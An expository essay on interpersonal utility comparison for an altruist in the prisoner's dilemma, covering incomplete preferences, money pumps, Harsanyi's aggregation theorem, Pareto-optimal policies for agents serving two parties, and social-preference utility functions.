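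No order on the complex numbers fits their arithmetic. In such an order, the product of two positive numbers would have to be positive, and so would the square of every number except 0. Then 1 would be positive, because it is 1², and −1 would be negative. But −1 is i², so it would also have to be positive.

The proof depends on multiplying pairs, so it doesn't show that A's welfare and B's can't be compared. If we only add and scale pairs, many orders are compatible with those operations. For example, A could rank pairs by x + y, or by x with y as a tie-breaker. So "X + Yi" amounts to a pair of real numbers, and the lack of an order compatible with multiplication has no bearing on welfare.

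The plane on which we draw complex numbers does offer a helpful picture. Suppose we draw A's payoff along the horizontal axis and B's along the vertical one, pick a direction at an angle t from A's axis, and measure how far each outcome lies in that direction. This projection gives every pair a single number:

x cos *t* + y sin *t*

At 0° only A's payoff counts, and at 90° only B's does. At 45° both payoffs have a weight of about 0.71, so the ranking is the same as for the sum. (Psychologists use this kind of angle to measure social value orientation.) For angles below 90°, dividing by cos t gives x + wy, where w = tan t is the number of A's units that one of B's units is worth, so choosing an angle means choosing an exchange rate. In the prisoner's dilemma, A cooperates if the angle is more than about 27°. If we divide B's numbers by four, the threshold rises to about 63°, so 45° is a natural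 compromise only if the units already match.

### What dominance leaves open

If A doesn't pick an angle, A can still use Pareto dominance, which ranks (2, 2) above (1, 1). But A can't choose between those two outcomes, because both players would have to change their moves. If B cooperates, A chooses between (2, 2) and (3, 0). If B defects, A chooses between (0, 3) and (1, 1). In both cases, A gains one unit by defecting and B loses two, so neither option dominates.

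Neither option dominates when A is unsure what B will do, either. If B is equally likely to cooperate and to defect, A's expected pair is (1, 2.5) from cooperating and (2, 0.5) from defecting. An altruist who relies on dominance alone can therefore regret mutual defection without having any reason to cooperate. Analyzing a game between two such altruists also requires a new definition of equilibrium, which game theorists have worked out for vector payoffs.

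### A range of exchange rates

Few people are that undecided. A might not know whether one unit of B's welfare is worth 0.6 or 2 units of A's, but be sure it is worth more than a hundredth of a unit. A can then keep a set of admissible exchange rates w and prefer one outcome to another when x + wy is higher for every w in the set, where x is A's welfare and y is B's. Cooperating lowers A's welfare by one unit and raises B's by two, so its advantage over defecting is 2w − 1, whatever B does.

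| Admissible rates (w) | Advantage of cooperating | What A prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 1 | Cooperating |
| 0.6 to 2 | 0.2 to 3 | Cooperating |
| 0.3 to 2 | −0.4 to 3 | Neither |
| Every positive rate | Anything above −1 | Neither |

A can rank all outcomes if it uses a single rate, but only by Pareto dominance if it allows every positive rate. With a range between these extremes, A can resolve the dilemma without being able to rank every pair of outcomes. With rates from 0.6 to 2, for example, A cooperates but can't rank (3, 0) against (0, 3), because the first is worth 3 and the second is worth anything from 1.8 to 6.

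Only the two ends of the range matter here, because the advantage rises steadily with w. This is also a weakness, since A's decision depends on the lower limit, and choosing 0.6 instead of 0.3 may be as hard to justify as a rate of exactly 1. The common units that Caradonna and Raines define don't set a lower limit, because they permit any ratio between two agents whose preferences are neither identical nor exactly opposed. A has to get the limits from evidence about how similar B is, or from a judgment about how much B ought to count.

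Amartya Sen proposed this approach for whole societies in 1970 and called it partial comparability. His example was Nero, who enjoyed himself while Rome burned. We can conclude that total welfare fell without knowing the exact exchange rate between Nero's pleasure and other Romans' suffering, as long as no admissible rate makes his gain as large as their losses.

In *Multiperson utility*, Baucells and Shapley (2008) allow both individuals and groups to have incomplete preferences, and ask how many of the gaps a group needs to fill. If a pair of people has complete joint preferences, they have in effect settled on an exchange rate between their utilities. Baucells and Shapley also add the Extended Pareto Rule, under which if two groups with no members in common both prefer one option to another, the combined group does too.

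This rule requires the exchange rates to be consistent. If one of B's units is worth 1.5 of A's and one of C's is worth 2 of B's, then one of C's must be worth 3 of A's. Except in degenerate cases, when every individual and every pair has complete preferences, groups of all sizes rank options by a weighted sum of utilities. A group of *n* people needs only *n* − 1 exchange rates to fix the weights, as long as these rates connect everyone. A large society therefore needs relatively few comparisons, but A and B still need the one that A was unable to make.

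### Preferences with gaps

A's preferences now violate the completeness condition of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, though they still satisfy transitivity and independence. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) reports that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves called it "very dubious" whether completeness was an appropriate idealisation, and that they imagined replacing the single utility number with a vector but didn't develop the idea. Robert Aumann gave the first systematic theory without completeness in 1962. He thought that none of the conditions described real people accurately, but that completeness was also hard to accept as a standard of rationality.

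An agent who can't rank two options will still pick one if forced to, perhaps at random, so a choice doesn't always reveal a preference. This weakens a common defence of completeness. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports it as "people, in the end, make choices". The statistician Leonard Savage saw that an inability to rank options is hard to distinguish from indifference. He chose to work with the relation "is not preferred to", which is complete because, of any two options, at least one is not preferred to the other. This makes the mathematics easier, but it treats an agent who can't rank two options as if they were indifferent.

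We can represent preferences with gaps by a set of utility functions. The agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, prove that such a set exists, and is essentially unique, if the agent satisfies the standard conditions apart from completeness. Their proof covers infinitely many outcomes as long as these form a compact metric space, but it requires a strong form of continuity. A weaker form is enough when there are finitely many outcomes, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but McCarthy and colleagues show that it isn't enough when there are infinitely many.

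A's range of exchange rates is a simple example, in which every utility function in the set has the form x + wy. *Coalition Preferences with Independent Prospects* represents complete preferences as a single ray and incomplete ones as a cone. On our plane, the rates from 0.6 to 2 fill a wedge between about 31° and 63°, entirely above the 27° threshold for A to cooperate. The rates from 0.3 to 2 fill a wedge that starts at about 17°, so the threshold falls inside it.

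B's preferences may be incomplete too. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) give individuals' indecision as one reason to allow incomplete preferences in social choice. If B can't rank two jobs, A can't represent B's preferences by assigning each job a single y. A then needs a set of utility functions for B as well as a set of exchange rates.

In population ethics, an incomplete ranking may leave open whether adding a person makes the world better. *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?* (Lederman, Tarsney and Spears, 2024) combines sets of utility functions with a Pareto condition and derives a theory with a set of critical levels. A critical level is the welfare at which an added life makes the world neither better nor worse. In this theory, one population is better than another only if it is better according to every critical level in the set.

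### The money pump

These theorems show that preferences with gaps can be orderly, but not that it is wise to have them. The usual objection is that other people can exploit the gaps. Suppose A's rates run from 0.3 to 2. Then (2, 2) is worth between 2.6 and 6 to A, so A has no preference between (2, 2) and either (3.1, 0) or (3, 0). But A prefers (3.1, 0) to (3, 0), since A gets more and B gets the same.

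1. A starts with (3.1, 0).
2. A trader offers to exchange it for (2, 2). A has no preference either way and accepts.
3. The trader offers to exchange (2, 2) for (3, 0). A again has no preference and accepts.
4. A now has (3, 0), which is worse than what A started with at every admissible rate.

The trader can repeat this with (2.9, 0), then (2.8, 0), and so on. The trades stop working once the first number falls below 2.6, because A then prefers (2, 2) at every admissible rate. A wider range of rates would let the trader take more.

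This pump is weaker than the one that threatens an agent with cyclic preferences, who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. That agent wants to make each trade, while A's preferences only permit the trades, so A could refuse any that isn't a clear improvement. *Why Not Subagents?* describes such an agent as a group of subagents who each have a veto. A subagent with the rate 0.3 would veto giving up (3.1, 0) for (2, 2), and the pump would never start. But what A ends up with would then depend on where A starts, because A would keep whichever of (3, 0) and (2, 2) A already had. Economists have used incomplete preferences to explain such attachment to the status quo, as Lederman notes in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023). In the prisoner's dilemma A has no status quo to keep, so the veto doesn't help A choose.

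A more flexible reply, which its supporters call the Caprice Rule, lets A make any trade except one for an option worse than something A has already passed up. After A trades (3.1, 0) for (2, 2), A must refuse (3, 0), so A can't complete the losing sequence. A still has the gap between (2, 2) and (3, 0), because A may choose either one if A hasn't already passed up something better.

The rule has drawbacks. A has to remember past options, because what A may choose depends on them as well as on what is available now. Someone with the same preferences who also has (2, 2) but never had (3.1, 0) could accept the offer that A has to refuse. A also has to look ahead, because if A gives up (3.1, 0) for something that will soon expire and leave only worse versions of (3.1, 0), A can no longer obey the rule. A contributor to the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?* accepts that an agent who follows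 the rule can avoid losing in pumps like this one only if it is non-myopic, meaning that it doesn't judge each trade in isolation.

Looking ahead within one sequence of trades may still not be enough. Suppose a coin is tossed. On heads, A has (3, 0) and can exchange it for (2, 2). On tails, A has (2, 2) and can exchange it for (3.1, 0). Before the toss, a plan to refuse whichever trade is offered gives A an even chance of (3, 0) or (2, 2). A plan to accept gives an even chance of (2, 2) or (3.1, 0), which is better at every rate. Yet A is offered only one of the trades, and in each trade neither option is better than the other, so the Caprice Rule allows A to refuse whichever way the coin lands.

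*Why Not Subagents?* uses similar reasoning to argue that subagents gain by agreeing in advance which trades to accept, in a way that makes the whole agent's preferences complete. The reply in the discussion is that the Caprice Rule already secures this gain. That seems right when A is offered the trades one after another, but not when a coin flip decides which one A is offered. A then needs a plan for both outcomes. If A plans to accept whichever trade it is offered, it chooses exactly as an agent with a single exchange rate between 0.5 and 0.55 would.

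### Small improvements under uncertainty

In *Take the sugar*, the philosopher Caspar Hare (2010) found a similar difficulty that involves no trading. He considers someone who has no preference between two items and would still have none if either became slightly better. Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, works through the puzzle with vouchers for two holidays, one in the Alps and one at the beach. A fair coin decides which voucher goes in which of two boxes. You can't see inside, but you know that one box also contains $20.

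| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetened box | Alps + $20 | Beach + $20 |
| Plain box | Beach | Alps |

It seems obvious that you should take the sweetened box, since each box gives you an even chance of either holiday and only that one has the $20. But $20 isn't enough to settle your choice between the holidays. So you know that, whichever way the coin landed, you don't prefer what is in the sweetened box to what is in the plain one. Why, then, should you be required to prefer the sweetened box?

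Doody shows that four plausible principles can't all be true if people may have gaps of this kind.

- Neutrality. You should be indifferent between options that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities.
- Strict dominance. You should prefer an option if you prefer its outcome however the coin lands.
- Sensitivity to sweetening. If you are indifferent between two options, anything you prefer to one of them you should also prefer to the other.
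- Never worse. If there is no way the coin could land in which you prefer the outcome of X to the outcome of Y, you aren't required to prefer X to Y.

Neutrality implies that you should be indifferent between the plain box and the sweetened box without its $20. Strict dominance implies that you should prefer the sweetened box to the same box without the $20. Sensitivity to sweetening then requires you to prefer the sweetened box to the plain one. This conflicts with the never-worse principle, which implies that nothing requires that preference.

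Hare would take the $20, because anything you can say for the plain box you can also say for the box with the $20. Miriam Schoenfield worries that a theory that demands this asks for more than getting valuable outcomes, which is what we care about. Doody points out a deeper disagreement about whether it matters which outcome goes with which side of the coin, once we know the outcomes and their probabilities. Supporters of neutrality think it doesn't, while supporters of the never-worse principle think it does because it affects what you can know about how your options actually compare.

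An altruist with a set of exchange rates has to side with Hare. Suppose the vouchers are for (3, 0) and (2, 2), and the sugar is an extra 0.1 for A. The sweetened box is worth (2.6, 1) on average and the plain box (2.5, 1), so the sweetened box is better at every rate. This also seems right because neither player has any reason to want the plain box. B has an even chance of 0 or 2 with either box, and A's chances are better with the sweetened one.

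Lederman makes a related objection to sets of utility functions. His example is a shopper with no settled exchange rate between apples and oranges, but the objection also applies to the prisoner's dilemma. If a coin toss selects the lone defector, the result is either (3, 0) or (0, 3). The average is (1.5, 1.5), which dominates mutual defection at (1, 1). But A prefers neither result to (1, 1) if A compares outcomes by dominance alone, or if A uses a wide range of rates, such as 0.3 to 3.

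Under Lederman's principle of Negative Dominance, one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. By this principle, A can't prefer the coin toss to mutual defection. Lederman proves that Negative Dominance conflicts with independence when preferences have gaps over a rich enough range of outcomes. He then constructs a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up independence. Someone who compares averages using a set of exchange rates keeps independence, so they have to give up Negative Dominance.

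Negative Dominance is attractive for apples and oranges, because the shopper will take home only one of the two results and prefers neither to what they already have. It is less attractive when each dimension is a person's welfare. If the payoffs are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, the coin toss gives each player an expected utility of 1.5, while mutual defection gives each player 1. An altruist who followed Negative Dominance would not prefer the toss to mutual defection, even though both players would.

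Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, use this kind of conflict to argue against the gaps. They combine Negative Dominance with the weak principle that a lottery is better if it gives some people unambiguously better chances and everyone else equally good ones. With modest further assumptions, the two principles rule out many forms of incomplete value. To keep both the gaps and the principle about people's prospects, an altruist must reject Negative Dominance. They will then sometimes prefer a gamble while knowing that they won't prefer its result, whatever it is, to what they gave up.

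## The argument that an altruist needs one number to choose

Defenders of a single number can accept the payoff pair (x, y) as a description of each outcome. They need to claim only that A has to rank the pairs, not that A's welfare and B's share a unit. On this view, A takes each pair as an input and assigns it one overall utility, U(x, y). Such a function exists if A's preferences over payoff pairs and over lotteries between them satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions.

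Suppose A likes mutual cooperation best of the four outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and mutual defection least, so we give them utilities of 1 and 0. A is indifferent between (3, 0) and a lottery with a 7/8 chance of mutual cooperation and a 1/8 chance of mutual defection, so U(3, 0) is 7/8. For (0, 3), A is indifferent when the chance of mutual cooperation is 1/8, so U(0, 3) is 1/8. A therefore cooperates whatever B does, because cooperating gives A a utility of 1 rather than 7/8 if B cooperates, and 1/8 rather than 0 if B defects.

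These four values fit the formula U(x, y) = 0.625x + 0.375y − 1. A's altruism weight, the number of units of A's own payoff that A would give up for one unit of B's, is 0.375/0.625 = 0.6. If we divide B's numbers by four, the weight becomes 2.4. Every outcome keeps its utility because A's answers were about outcomes, not numbers, so A still cooperates. The selfless A who added the numbers switched to defecting after the same change because that A kept the weight at 1 even though B's unit had changed.

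None of this measures B's welfare. Green (2019), in *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, separates people's interests, which need not rank every pair of situations, from their preferences, which do. In one of his examples, A would move from a mansion to a cottage if this let B move from a mansion to a palace, but not if it let B move from a hovel to a cottage. Green interprets this as A's judgment that the palace would make more difference to B's interests than the cottage would. Most people would probably judge the opposite, and A's utility function can't show who is right, because the only comparison between A and B it contains is the one A has already made.

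U also does not have to be a weighted sum. To split A's utility into a part for A and a part for B, we need further assumptions, including one that Green calls separability. Separability excludes, for example, someone who wants other people to get a little richer if they are poorer than he is and a little poorer if they are richer. That person may still have complete preferences and a single utility function.

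### From having to choose to having a preference

The theorem guarantees A a utility function only if A's preferences meet its conditions, and they can fail to even if A ranks every option. For example, A might compare options by A's own expected payoff and use B's only to break ties. A then prefers (3, 0) to (2, 2), and (2, 2) to (2, 0). Continuity requires some lottery between (3, 0) and (2, 0) to be as good as (2, 2). But any chance of (3, 0), however small, raises A's expected payoff above 2 and makes the lottery better than (2, 2), while with no chance of (3, 0) the lottery is worse. So A can rank every option, but no single number per outcome represents A's preferences over lotteries.

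Completeness is harder to defend. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, lists it among the conditions of rationality without arguing for it. Having to choose doesn't make preferences complete, because, as we saw, someone who can't rank two options can still pick one. Choices made this way may not fit any single utility function. A might take (3, 0) over (2, 2) one day and (2, 2) over (3.1, 0) the next. If both choices revealed preferences, (3, 0) would have to be at least as good as (3.1, 0), which is impossible if A prefers more for A when B gets the same.

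A better argument is based on many choices taken together. Suppose A gets ten chances in spring to give up 1 unit so that B gains 2, and ten chances in autumn to give up 1 unit so that B gains 3. If A's admissible exchange rates run from 0.3 to 2, A has no preference on any of these occasions, and might help B every time in spring and never in autumn. A then loses 10 units and B gains 20. Helping only in autumn would have given B 30 units for the same loss to A.

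Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove a general result of this kind for an agent acting for two parties. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in every situation it might meet. If the agent can choose between policies at random, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the two parties' expected utilities. So an altruist who wants to avoid the kind of waste in the example has to act as if they had settled on one pair of weights.

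This is a good reason for A to choose consistently, but it doesn't show that A has complete preferences. A could pick a rate of 0.6 and stick to it while still thinking 0.4 would have been just as reasonable. The argument also assumes that A can treat the spring and autumn choices as parts of one plan, and that only the totals matter. A doesn't have to calculate anything, either. Hänni points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about behaviour, so an agent can satisfy it without any concept of utility.

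### Whether the payoffs already include altruism

If U(x, y) is A's all-in utility, x and y must be something else. But many game theorists, including Ken Binmore, take the payoffs in a game to be all-in utilities from the start. Lehtinen (2011) explains in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* that Binmore distinguishes modelling a game from analysing it. Modelling includes deciding what the players want, so everything that motivates them, including any altruism, must go into the payoffs at this stage. Analysing means working out what the players will do with those payoffs fixed.

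Suppose that each player's altruism weight is 0.3 and that this covers all of their concern for the other. The third column of the table gives A's all-in utility, x + 0.3y. The last column shows the result of mistaking the all-in utilities for personal payoffs and adding 0.3 of B's all-in utility to A's.

| Outcome | A's personal payoff | A's all-in utility | Altruism counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
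| A defects alone | 3 | 3 | 3.27 |
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2.6 | 3.38 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1.3 | 1.69 |
| A cooperates alone | 0 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

A's all-in utilities are in the same order as A's personal payoffs, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma and A defects. In the last column, A does better by cooperating whatever B does. Counting the altruism twice raises A's effective weight from 0.3 to 0.6/1.09, or about 0.55, just above the 0.5 that A needs to cooperate.

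Binmore also makes the stronger claim that payoffs simply record choices. On this view, we give A a higher payoff for defecting because we have learned that A would defect, and it is then a tautology that A defects in a prisoner's dilemma. Lehtinen agrees that anyone who cooperates wasn't really in a prisoner's dilemma, but denies that choices in a game can define its payoffs. The players never get to choose between (2, 2) and (1, 1), for instance, so their choices in the game can't reveal which of these they prefer. And if we had to see how people play before writing down the payoffs, there would be nothing left to analyse. Lehtinen concludes that payoffs represent preferences.

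In *Why do people cooperate?* (2006), Binmore accepts that most people make small sacrifices for strangers and that a few sometimes make big ones. He also accepts that any consistent behaviour fits some utility function, and that with enough parameters any behaviour can count as consistent. An altruistic utility function is therefore informative only if it predicts what people do in new situations, and Binmore thinks that those proposed so far have failed this test. (A later section covers the experiments.)

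A single all-in number can't capture Amartya Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment. A helps B out of sympathy if B's misery makes A miserable too, and out of commitment if A expects to end up worse off than by doing nothing. Binmore would include both motives in A's payoffs. That may be enough to predict that A helps, but helping then has the highest payoff in both cases, so the payoffs no longer show that the committed A expects to be worse off. To describe that loss, we also need A's personal payoff.

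The economist Jörgen Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, comes to a similar conclusion from laboratory experiments. Experimenters decide how much money each player gets, but they usually guess the players' preferences. Weibull calls the rules and payments a *game protocol*, which becomes a game only when we add the players' preferences. In his example, a proposer offers a responder either half or a tenth of a sum of money. The responder has to accept the half but can reject the tenth, in which case neither gets anything. If both players care only about money, the proposer should offer a tenth and the responder should accept it. Many experiments have found larger offers, and researchers at first took these as evidence against a standard solution in game theory. But if the responder would rather have nothing than accept a tenth, and the proposer knows this, the same theory predicts an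 offer of half. Even this small protocol could become any of 36 games, because each of the two players could rank the three possible outcomes in six ways.

Weibull's evidence also creates a problem for U(x, y) if x and y are amounts of money. Responders seem more willing to accept a tenth when the proposer's only alternative was to offer nothing than when the proposer could have offered half. The same pair of amounts can therefore have different utilities depending on what the proposer could have done instead. Weibull solves this by defining preferences over whole courses of play. Each course of play still has one number, but the payoff pair alone no longer determines it.

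A player's preferences may even depend on the other player's preferences. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two people divides the money, and each wants to share equally if and only if the other does. Two different games fit this protocol, one between generous players and one between selfish ones. If a younger brother always wants what his older brother wants, but the older brother always wants something different from the younger, there may be no consistent game. Weibull expects such cases to be uncommon in most situations economists study.

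The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Binmore's rule applies to analysing a game whose payoffs are already settled, while Weibull is concerned with finding out which game people are playing. An altruist adds up the payoffs at this earlier stage, when each one still represents only one person's own welfare.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* contains a theorem about what form the single number must take. The theorem concerns A's *moral preferences*, which rank outcomes by how good A thinks they are overall, not by how good they are for A. It rests on three assumptions.

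- Each person's own preferences over lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
- A's moral preferences satisfy them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, A is morally indifferent between them.

If x and y are A's and B's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, it follows that we can represent A's moral preferences by

W = c + ax + by

where a, b and c are constants. The prisoner's dilemma is small enough for a complete proof.

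1. A coin toss between (3, 0) and (0, 3) gives each player an expected utility of 1.5, and so does a coin toss between (2, 2) and (1, 1).
2. Both players are indifferent between the two tosses, so A must be morally indifferent as well. The expected values of W must then be equal, so W(3, 0) + W(0, 3) = W(2, 2) + W(1, 1).
3. We can always choose a, b and c so that the formula gives the right values for (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), because these three points don't lie on one line.
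4. By step 2, W(2, 2) must be (c + 3a) + (c + 3b) − (c + a + b) = c + 2a + 2b. This is also what the formula gives for (2, 2), so it fits all four outcomes.

Hänni's proof for any number of people and outcomes uses the same idea. If W depended on anything besides the individuals' utilities, we could shift a little probability between outcomes in a way that changed the expected value of W without changing anyone's expected utility. A would then have a moral preference between two lotteries even though everyone was indifferent between them, which the third assumption forbids.

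If we divide B's numbers by four, the term b × y becomes 4b × (y/4). The weight on B's utility quadruples, and W stays the same for every outcome. The theorem therefore needs no common unit, but it doesn't provide one either. Weights of 1 and 0.01 satisfy it as well as equal weights do, and so does W = −x − y, which ranks an outcome lower when either person is better off. To exclude negative weights, we have to assume that if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does A. Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* states the theorem as a plain sum, with a suitable scale chosen for each person, so the choice of scales replaces the choice of weights.

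In a separate argument for equal weights, Harsanyi imagines an impartial observer who chooses as if they had an equal chance of being each person. But the observer has to compare being A with being B, so the problem of interpersonal comparison remains.

It also matters whether x and y are personal payoffs. Suppose A is selfish, while B cares about A's payoff as much as B's own. If we add their utilities, including B's concern for A, we get x + (y + x) = 2x + y, so A's payoff counts twice as much as B's. Hänni suggests that we may have reason to accept the third assumption only when each person's preferences are based on their own welfare.

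### Fair chances and equal results

Harsanyi's second assumption seems least plausible when A has to decide who gets something that two people can't share. Suppose A thinks that (3, 0) and (0, 3) are equally good. Independence then implies that a coin toss between them is exactly as good as choosing either one. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss seems better, because it gives both people a fair chance.

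Harsanyi's defenders can reply that losing a fair toss is a different outcome from losing because A favoured the other person. If so, a preference for the toss doesn't violate independence, but the payoff pairs no longer describe everything that matters morally. And if we treat every apparent violation as a sign that the outcomes need more detail, independence rules out very little.

Diamond's side has a similar difficulty. Suppose A tosses the coin and it selects (3, 0). A can still choose between (3, 0) and a new toss. If a toss is better than (3, 0), A should toss again, and so on for ever. To justify stopping, A has to say that (3, 0) is better now than before the toss because B has already had a fair chance. So both sides end up treating an outcome's history as part of the outcome.

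Someone who cares about equal results can object to the second step of the proof. The toss between (2, 2) and (1, 1) always leaves the two people equally well off, while the toss between (3, 0) and (0, 3) never does. Greaves notes that people who think equality is valuable in itself have a principled reason to reject conditions like Harsanyi's third assumption. Harsanyi's supporters can ask for whose sake A would prefer the first toss, since neither person prefers it. An egalitarian would have to answer that a result can be better without improving anyone's prospects.

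### Whether the utilities measure welfare

Sen and the economist John Weymark accept Harsanyi's mathematics but deny that it supports utilitarianism, because utilitarians want to add up welfare and Harsanyi adds up numbers constructed from choices between gambles.

Suppose each person's true welfare is the square of their utility. Mutual cooperation then gives each player a welfare of 4, for a total of 8, while a lone defection gives a total of 9. With equal weights, W is higher for mutual cooperation, but a utilitarian who adds welfare would prefer the lone defection. Harsanyi's sum here adds the square roots of people's welfare, so a gain counts for more the worse off a person is, which is closer to *prioritarianism* than to utilitarianism.

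Greaves replies that the objection assumes a precise scale of welfare that may never have existed. Before decision theory, words like "welfare" and "happiness" didn't determine how large one gain was compared with another, even within one person's life. Harsanyi proposed a way to make the words precise and then asked whether utilitarianism was true with the words defined that way. Greaves therefore thinks the dispute is mostly about the meaning of words.

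This reply is convincing if we have no other way to measure gains in welfare. But if Ng is right that we can count barely perceptible steps of happiness, that count might not match the measure we get from people's choices between gambles. The difference would be more than verbal, because an altruist would have to decide whether to respect B's attitude to risk or to maximise B's happiness.

### When the two people have different beliefs

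So far, everyone has agreed on the probabilities. Critch and Russell give an example in which two people disagree. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from all of it. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. So before they see the cake, both prefer the second policy.

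A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities cannot follow this policy. It would give one of them the whole cake only if that person's weight were at least twice the other's, which can't be true of both. With any fixed weights, at least one of them expects no more than 20.

The robot has to change the weights once it sees the cake. Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal policy must evaluate how good each action is for a party using that party's own beliefs, and must multiply each party's initial weight by the probability that the party gave to what the robot has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their new weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1, and Alice gets the whole cake, as if she had won a bet with Bob. If they had the same beliefs, both weights would always change by the same factor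 and their ratio would stay fixed, so Harsanyi's formula is a special case. The result assumes that each party knows what the other believes and that they still disagree.

Desai, Critch and Russell, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested such an agent in a simulated world of squares. One party wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always succeeded. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed one move in five failed. The agent first headed for goal 2, but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. Each success had multiplied the first party's relative weight by 1/0.8, so that weight had grown about sixfold. When the researchers made the ground slippery, the first move failed and the first party's weight dropped to zero. Desai and colleagues point out that a party losing in this way may be tempted to end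 the cooperation.

This makes sense for a machine whose owners have to agree on a policy before they build it. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worries that if joint ownership isn't attractive enough, people or countries will build separate, competing machines. It makes less sense for an altruist, because Bob needs cake just as much after guessing its colour wrongly. The bet gives Alice and Bob a total utility of 30 whatever colour the cake is, while splitting the cake gives them 40. They both expect to gain from the bet only because each thinks the other is probably wrong.

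Greaves cites an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that we should defer to people about their tastes but not about matters of fact. An altruist who accepts this can keep the weights fixed and use their own beliefs about the cake. With equal weights, the altruist would split the cake, even though Alice and Bob would both have preferred the bet.

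## How altruism is written into a utility function

An altruist with complete and consistent preferences has some utility function U(x, y), but consistency alone doesn't settle its shape. The simplest candidate is a weighted sum of the two personal payoffs:

U_A = x + ay

Here *a* is A's altruism weight. It is 0 if A is selfish and 1 if A is selfless and adds the payoffs. The weight can also be negative. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* lists spite and envy alongside altruism as *social preferences*, and says that with spite or envy, benefits to others may reduce a person's own utility.

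In our prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always lowers A's payoff by 1 and raises B's by 2, so cooperation becomes dominant once *a* exceeds 1/2. In other prisoner's dilemmas, the threshold can depend on B's move. If B cooperates, A does better by cooperating when *a* exceeds (T − R)/(R − S). If B defects, *a* must exceed (P − S)/(T − P).

| Payoffs T, R, P, S | Weight needed against a cooperator | Weight needed against a defector | Two players with a weight of 0.4 |
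|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Both defect |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 1/4 | Each wants to do the opposite of the other |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 1/3 | 1 | Each wants to do the same as the other |

The same moderate altruism can leave one dilemma unchanged, turn another into a contest over who gives way, and turn a third into a problem of trust.

The formula also assumes that A cares only about results. In *Distribution*, Collins distinguishes this pure altruism from impure altruism, in which people get satisfaction from doing good. If cooperating gives A satisfaction worth *k* whatever happens to B, A cooperates when 2a + k is more than 1. Someone with no concern for B would then cooperate if *k* were more than 1.

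Psychologists who study *social value orientation* use the angle described earlier, whose tangent is the altruism weight. If A has a weight of 1/2 and can pick any payoff pair on a circle of radius 10 around (0, 0), A picks about (8.9, 4.5), which is at 27°. Psychologists ask people to choose between several ways of dividing money with a stranger, then convert the choices into an angle. They call people near 0° individualists, those near 45° prosocial and those near 90° altruists. People well below 0° are competitive, since they will give up some of their own money so that the other person gets less.

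An angle can describe an A who cares only about B, which no finite weight on y can do. But people with different aims can have the same angle. The pair at 45°, about (7.1, 7.1), has the highest total on the circle and is also an equal split, so someone who wants the highest total and someone who wants equality would both choose it. Given a choice between (5, 0) and (2, 2), the first person would choose (5, 0) and the second (2, 2). No single weight on y describes the second person's preferences.

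### Weights that depend on who is ahead

Economists often use a formula with *constant elasticity of substitution*, which they also use to describe how a firm can replace labour with machines:

U_A = [(1 − s)x^q + sy^q]^(1/q)

The number *s* is the share of concern that goes to B, and *q* is at most 1. This is the power mean that Berdoz and Wattenhofer use for a whole society, except that the two people can have different weights. For a small gain to B, A would give up

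s/(1 − s) × (x/y)^(1−q)

units of A's own payoff per unit of B's. If q = 1, this rate is constant and we are back at the weighted sum. As q approaches 0, the rate becomes proportional to x/y. With equal shares, an A who has three times as much as B would give up three units for one of B's, while an A who has a third as much would give up only a third of a unit. As q falls further, A cares more and more about whoever has less.

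In this formula A always prefers B to have more. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model of *inequity aversion* in 1999 in which that isn't so. For two people, it is

U_A = x − e × max(y − x, 0) − g × max(x − y, 0)

where *e* measures how much A minds being behind (envy) and *g* how much A minds being ahead (guilt). Fehr and Schmidt assume that envy is at least as strong as guilt.

| Outcome | Payoff pair | A's utility |
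|---|---|---|
| A defects alone | (3, 0) | 3 − 3g |
| Both cooperate | (2, 2) | 2 |
| Both defect | (1, 1) | 1 |
| A cooperates alone | (0, 3) | −3e |

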